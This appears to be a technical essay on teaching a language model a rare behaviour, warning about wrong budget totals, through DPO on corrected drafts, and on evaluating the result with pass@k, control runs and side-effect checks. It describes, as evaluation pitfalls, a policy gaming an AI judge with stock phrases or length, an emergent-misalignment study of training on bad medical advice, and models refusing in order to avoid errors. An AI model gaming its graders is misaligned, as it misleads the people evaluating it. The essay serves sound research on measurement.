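An edited letter can be improbable under the policy because of the behaviour itself or because its wording differs from the policy's own for no useful reason. The behaviour is improbable whoever writes it. Under the user's original request, the first token of the warning has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 whether it came from the policy, an editor or a stronger model. Keeping the draft's opening or having the policy write the correction reduces the needless differences in wording. The improbable behaviour has to remain somewhere in the response, because the policy can learn little from a correction whose tokens are all already likely.

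Keeping corrections close to the model's own writing can also remove useful content. A policy that writes its own corrections can learn from them only what it can already do with help. It can add up a column of figures when prompted by a critique, but it can't supply a tax rate that changed after its training ended unless the critique includes the new rate. A correction that keeps the draft's opening also keeps its plan. If the mistake is in the first sentence, as when the letter opens with a promise that the project fits within a limit of 45,000, there is almost nothing before it to keep.

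A developer can start by giving the policy a short critique of each draft and measuring how many of its revisions contain a correct warning. When a revision does, it is the better training text. For the remaining drafts, a stronger model or an editor can rewrite from the last point at which the draft was still sound. These harder cases need to stay in the dataset even though their text is less familiar to the policy. If the developer keeps only corrections the policy could write itself, the data will mostly contain obvious errors, and the policy may learn to warn only about those.

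## Testing whether training taught the new behaviour

Training has worked if the policy warns users about wrong totals in ordinary use. The developer tests this by sampling letters for budgets that were not in the training data and counting the correct warnings. The prompt should contain only the user's request, because the policy could often write the warning even before training when the prompt included a critique or a principle.

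### Why a better training score is not enough

A preference margin can widen while the warning stays unlikely. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a more general reason to distrust the DPO loss. They compare it with the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers a fresh sample from the model to one from a comparison model. The loss covers only the stored pairs, so if training ranks those pairs better but moves most of the probability to a third, worse response, the loss and the win rate both fall. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower loss can come with a lower win rate even when every pair comes from the current policy, and advise choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss.

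A high win rate doesn't show that the model learned a rare behaviour either. A judge could prefer the trained policy's letters 70% of the time because they read better, even if none of them mentions the error.

An AI judge may also favour a worse answer because of its position or length, as Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) note in *Opening LLM Judges*. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reviews the ten legal questions with the largest gains in judge score. Every improved answer was longer, and the judges did not penalise the length. The paper attributes the gains to more methodical legal reasoning, but the scores alone can't show whether reasoning or length caused them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised its score by exploiting the judge's sensitivity to keywords. A policy could similarly raise its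 score by opening every letter with "I have checked the figures".

The final test should therefore count warnings that give both figures correctly, as in the screening of the pairs. If the same program screens the pairs and scores the final test, a person should read a sample of the letters it accepts and rejects, because the policy may have learned from revisions that the program wrongly accepted.

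### Measuring before and after training

Before training, the developer sets aside the test prompts, writes down the scoring rule and samples from the untrained policy. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples, which could be 30 letters for each of 1,000 budgets.

It is usually better to add budgets than to draw more letters for each one. Yang (2026) shows why in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, which compares models before and after training on the same $m$ prompts. Let $\Delta_i$ be the true change on prompt $i$, $\psi_i$ its estimate from samples, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ the success rates before and after training. The variance of the average estimated change is

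$$\frac{1}{m}\Big\{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\psi_i \mid p_i, q_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Drawing more samples per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. In one of Yang's simulations, about a million samples detected a real loss 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 prompts and 49% of the time when spread over 1,000.

After training, the developer repeats the test with the same prompts, temperature and length limit. The length limit can change the result. When Yang compared a mathematics model with its starting model, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers but only 12.2% of the trained model's, which made the training look more effective than it was. A tight limit on the budget letters would cut off any warning at the end.

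The developer then tests reworded requests and unfamiliar documents. These invented results show why it helps to report each kind separately:

| Test prompts | Warnings before training | Warnings after training |
|---|---|---|
| New budgets with a wrong total | 0.01% | 88% |
| The same budgets, with the request reworded | 0.01% | 81% |
| Budgets with a duplicated line | 0.02% | 34% |
| Invoices with the wrong tax | 0.02% | 12% |
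| Budgets with no error | 0% | 6% |

This policy has learned to check totals, mostly regardless of how the user words the request, but not to check documents in general. If the developer wanted a general checking skill, the next batch of revisions should include duplicated lines and invoices.

The last row gives the false-alarm rate, which is 6%. Most real budgets probably add up, so even this rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users send a budget with a wrong total. The policy correctly warns about 18 of those budgets and wrongly objects to about 59 of the other 980, so roughly three in four warnings are false. For at least half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require around 300 letters for correct budgets, with no false alarms.

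### New behaviour or a rare one made common

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ samples, or $1-(1-p)^k$ for a prompt with success rate $p$. A benchmark reports the average over its prompts. Researchers usually draw $n \ge k$ samples per prompt, count the $c$ successes and estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 256 samples, for example, the estimate of pass@16 is 16/256, or 6.25%.

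A user sees one letter, so pass@1 determines whether training succeeded. Pass@$k$ at larger values of $k$ helps show what kind of change training made. *KARL* (2026), a report on training search agents, gives the usual reasoning. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@$k$ rises for small $k$ but hardly changes for large $k$, whereas if training teaches something new, pass@$k$ rises at every $k$.

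How large $k$ must be depends on how rare the behaviour was:

| Success rate per sample | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1,000 | Pass@30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 30% | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose training raises the rate of warnings from 1 in 10,000 to 30%. The model could already produce warnings before training, when its pass@30,000 was 95%, but the rise in pass@1,000 from 9.5% to 100% could make the ability look new. In *KARL*, the trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than its starting model's best of sixteen. That is a large practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not have found the same answers.

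No finite test can prove that a behaviour was absent rather than rare. For the budget letter, that distinction mainly helps the developer decide whether the policy's own samples could have supplied the training data.

### What the reinforcement learning debate adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them at large $k$. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. By contrast, training a smaller model on reasoning written by a stronger one improved its results at every $k$ they tested. Yue and colleagues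 conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while text from a stronger model can add new ones.

Other results complicate the first half of that conclusion. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of programming puzzles at pass@128 before training and all of them afterwards. If the researchers made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its success rate before training could still have been about 1 in 4,000. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows how easily a test can miss existing ability. Training appeared to teach a model to solve 29 problems it had previously failed when always choosing the most likely token, but the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 random samples.

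Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can make real gains even when its average falls. During training, some problems with no successes in 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. A problem with no successes in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so sampling again would produce some successes even without training. This objection applies less to their other experiment, in which training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks.

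Yang found that many of the published reversals at large $k$ could be sampling noise. All four models retested from Yue and colleagues' study fell behind their starting models at some $k$. Only one of these reversals passed Yang's statistical test, and only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing many models. On 1,060 new problems with a longer token limit, two smaller models showed a real reversal, but two larger ones didn't.

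The average also hid large differences between problems. One starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. For each of the two smaller models, removing the 33 problems that only the starting model ever solved eliminated the reversal. A developer should likewise compare warning rates budget by budget, in case training has made the policy miss errors it used to catch.

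Yang's closest test to training on revisions compares SFT on supplied solutions with reinforcement learning from the same starting model. On 3,000 new problems, the SFT model solved more than the starting model at every $k$ up to 4,096, where it led by 24 problems. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the starting model at around $k = 200$ and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it, although only one of these reversals met Yang's strict criterion. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' smaller comparison of the two methods, but neither comparison tested preference pairs.

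Whether training teaches new behaviour also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions mainly made existing solutions more frequent, while reinforcement learning directly from a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. A developer who fine-tunes before running DPO should therefore measure the policy before and after SFT, and again after DPO.

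All of these measurements need to use the same sampling settings. Wang, Li and Lu (2024) report in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a round of DPO barely changed pass@1 but clearly raised pass@10. They measured pass@1 by always taking the most likely token and pass@10 by sampling at temperature 0.7, so the two results don't describe the same output distribution.

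### Three control runs

A rise in warnings shows that the policy changed, and control runs help show which part of the training caused the change. Each run starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts and number of training steps.

In the paraphrase control, the reviser rewords each draft without adding the warning, and DPO treats the reworded letter as the chosen response. This run should produce few warnings, so it mainly helps explain other changes. If its letters also grow longer or stop mentioning the total, the reviser's style or the training itself is probably responsible.

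The second control is SFT on the same revisions. The developer should choose a suitable learning rate for each method, because a single shared rate can make either one look ineffective.

The third run uses an equal number of on-policy pairs. The model writes two letters per prompt, and a judge prefers a letter with a correct warning. At a rate of 1 correct warning in 10,000 letters, almost none of the pairs will contain one. Sampling costs less than revision, so a further run that matched spending instead of the number of pairs would be a fairer guide to which method to buy.

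| Control | If it produces as many correct warnings as the revision pairs | If it produces far fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases without the warning | Something other than the correction caused the rise, or the scoring is faulty | The content of the correction matters |
| SFT on the same revisions | The rejected drafts and the preference loss were unnecessary | Contrasting the revision with the draft helped |
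| On-policy pairs | Revisions were unnecessary, and the first measurement may have been too low | The revisions supplied something the samples lacked |

If the SFT model produces many more warnings than the DPO model, the revisions contain the behaviour but the policy didn't learn it from the preference loss. If neither model produces many warnings, the developer should check the data and the learning rates before concluding that the policy can't learn the behaviour.

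### Correcting harmful examples instead of deleting them

Epifano (2026) ran similar controls in *Correct, Don't Delete*, a study of emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples to behave badly on unrelated questions. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Depending on the run, Epifano left some of the bad answers alone, deleted them or replaced them with an AI system's correct answers to the same questions. Every run had the same number of training steps.

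Each model then answered 56 unrelated questions 20 times, and an AI judge counted the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. With the data unchanged, the rate was 28.5%. The other rates, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, were as follows:

| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

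Correction clearly did better than deletion at 25% and 50%, but the difference at 10% was inconclusive. At 25%, correction also did better by 5.1 percentage points on a second model and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice.

In the paraphrase control, an AI system reworded 10% of the bad answers with instructions to keep their claims. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, about 1.2 points higher than with the unchanged data (95% confidence interval −1.0 to +3.3). Rewording therefore showed no clear benefit, but three seeds were too few to settle the comparison. Paraphrasing 25% or 50% of the answers would have been a stronger test, because correction had larger effects at those levels.

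Epifano also tested whether the rewriter needed an explicit safety instruction. After deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers, Epifano added answers to unrelated questions about topics such as bicycles and pets. Telling the rewriter to be careful and honest and to avoid harm lowered the misalignment rate by only 0.85 points compared with a neutral instruction, which was within the margin the study had set for treating the two as equivalent. This result applies to harmless questions. It doesn't show that a safety instruction is useless for correcting the medical answers, because the instruction for that task already asked for safe advice.

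Some of the benefit came from adding good data of any kind. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. In another experiment, 107 training steps on corrections lowered an already misaligned model's rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training instead on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and training on ordinary conversations lowered it to 14.9%. A developer could add a similar control for the budget letter by running SFT on good letters for other documents.

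All of this training was supervised, so the study tests the content of corrections, not preference losses. It also measured how well training removed a bad behaviour that training had introduced, which may be easier than teaching a behaviour the model has hardly ever shown.

### Measuring side effects

Standard benchmarks may miss the damage. In Epifano's study, accuracy on groups of multiple-choice questions stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, while judged scores for medical answers fell from about 93 out of 100 to between 35 and 40 after training on the unchanged data. The developer should measure the letters directly, using the same prompts before and after training:

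- **Omission.** Count how many letters still state the total, the purpose of the project and the other facts the user supplied. OPA-DPO's image descriptions became more accurate partly by mentioning fewer real objects.
- **Length.** Compare lengths with the warning removed, and include letters for correct budgets, which should not have grown at all.
- **Repetition.** Record how many responses repeat a phrase over and over or reach the length limit.
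- **Lost helpfulness.** Check that the policy still writes the letter as well as giving the warning. People who don't know which model wrote which response should also compare answers to ordinary requests that have nothing to do with budgets.

Refusals need a separate count, because a model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. After Epifano's additional training on ordinary conversations, a search for typical refusal phrases found 139 to 151 matches among each model's 1,120 answers, compared with 71 to 80 after training on corrections.
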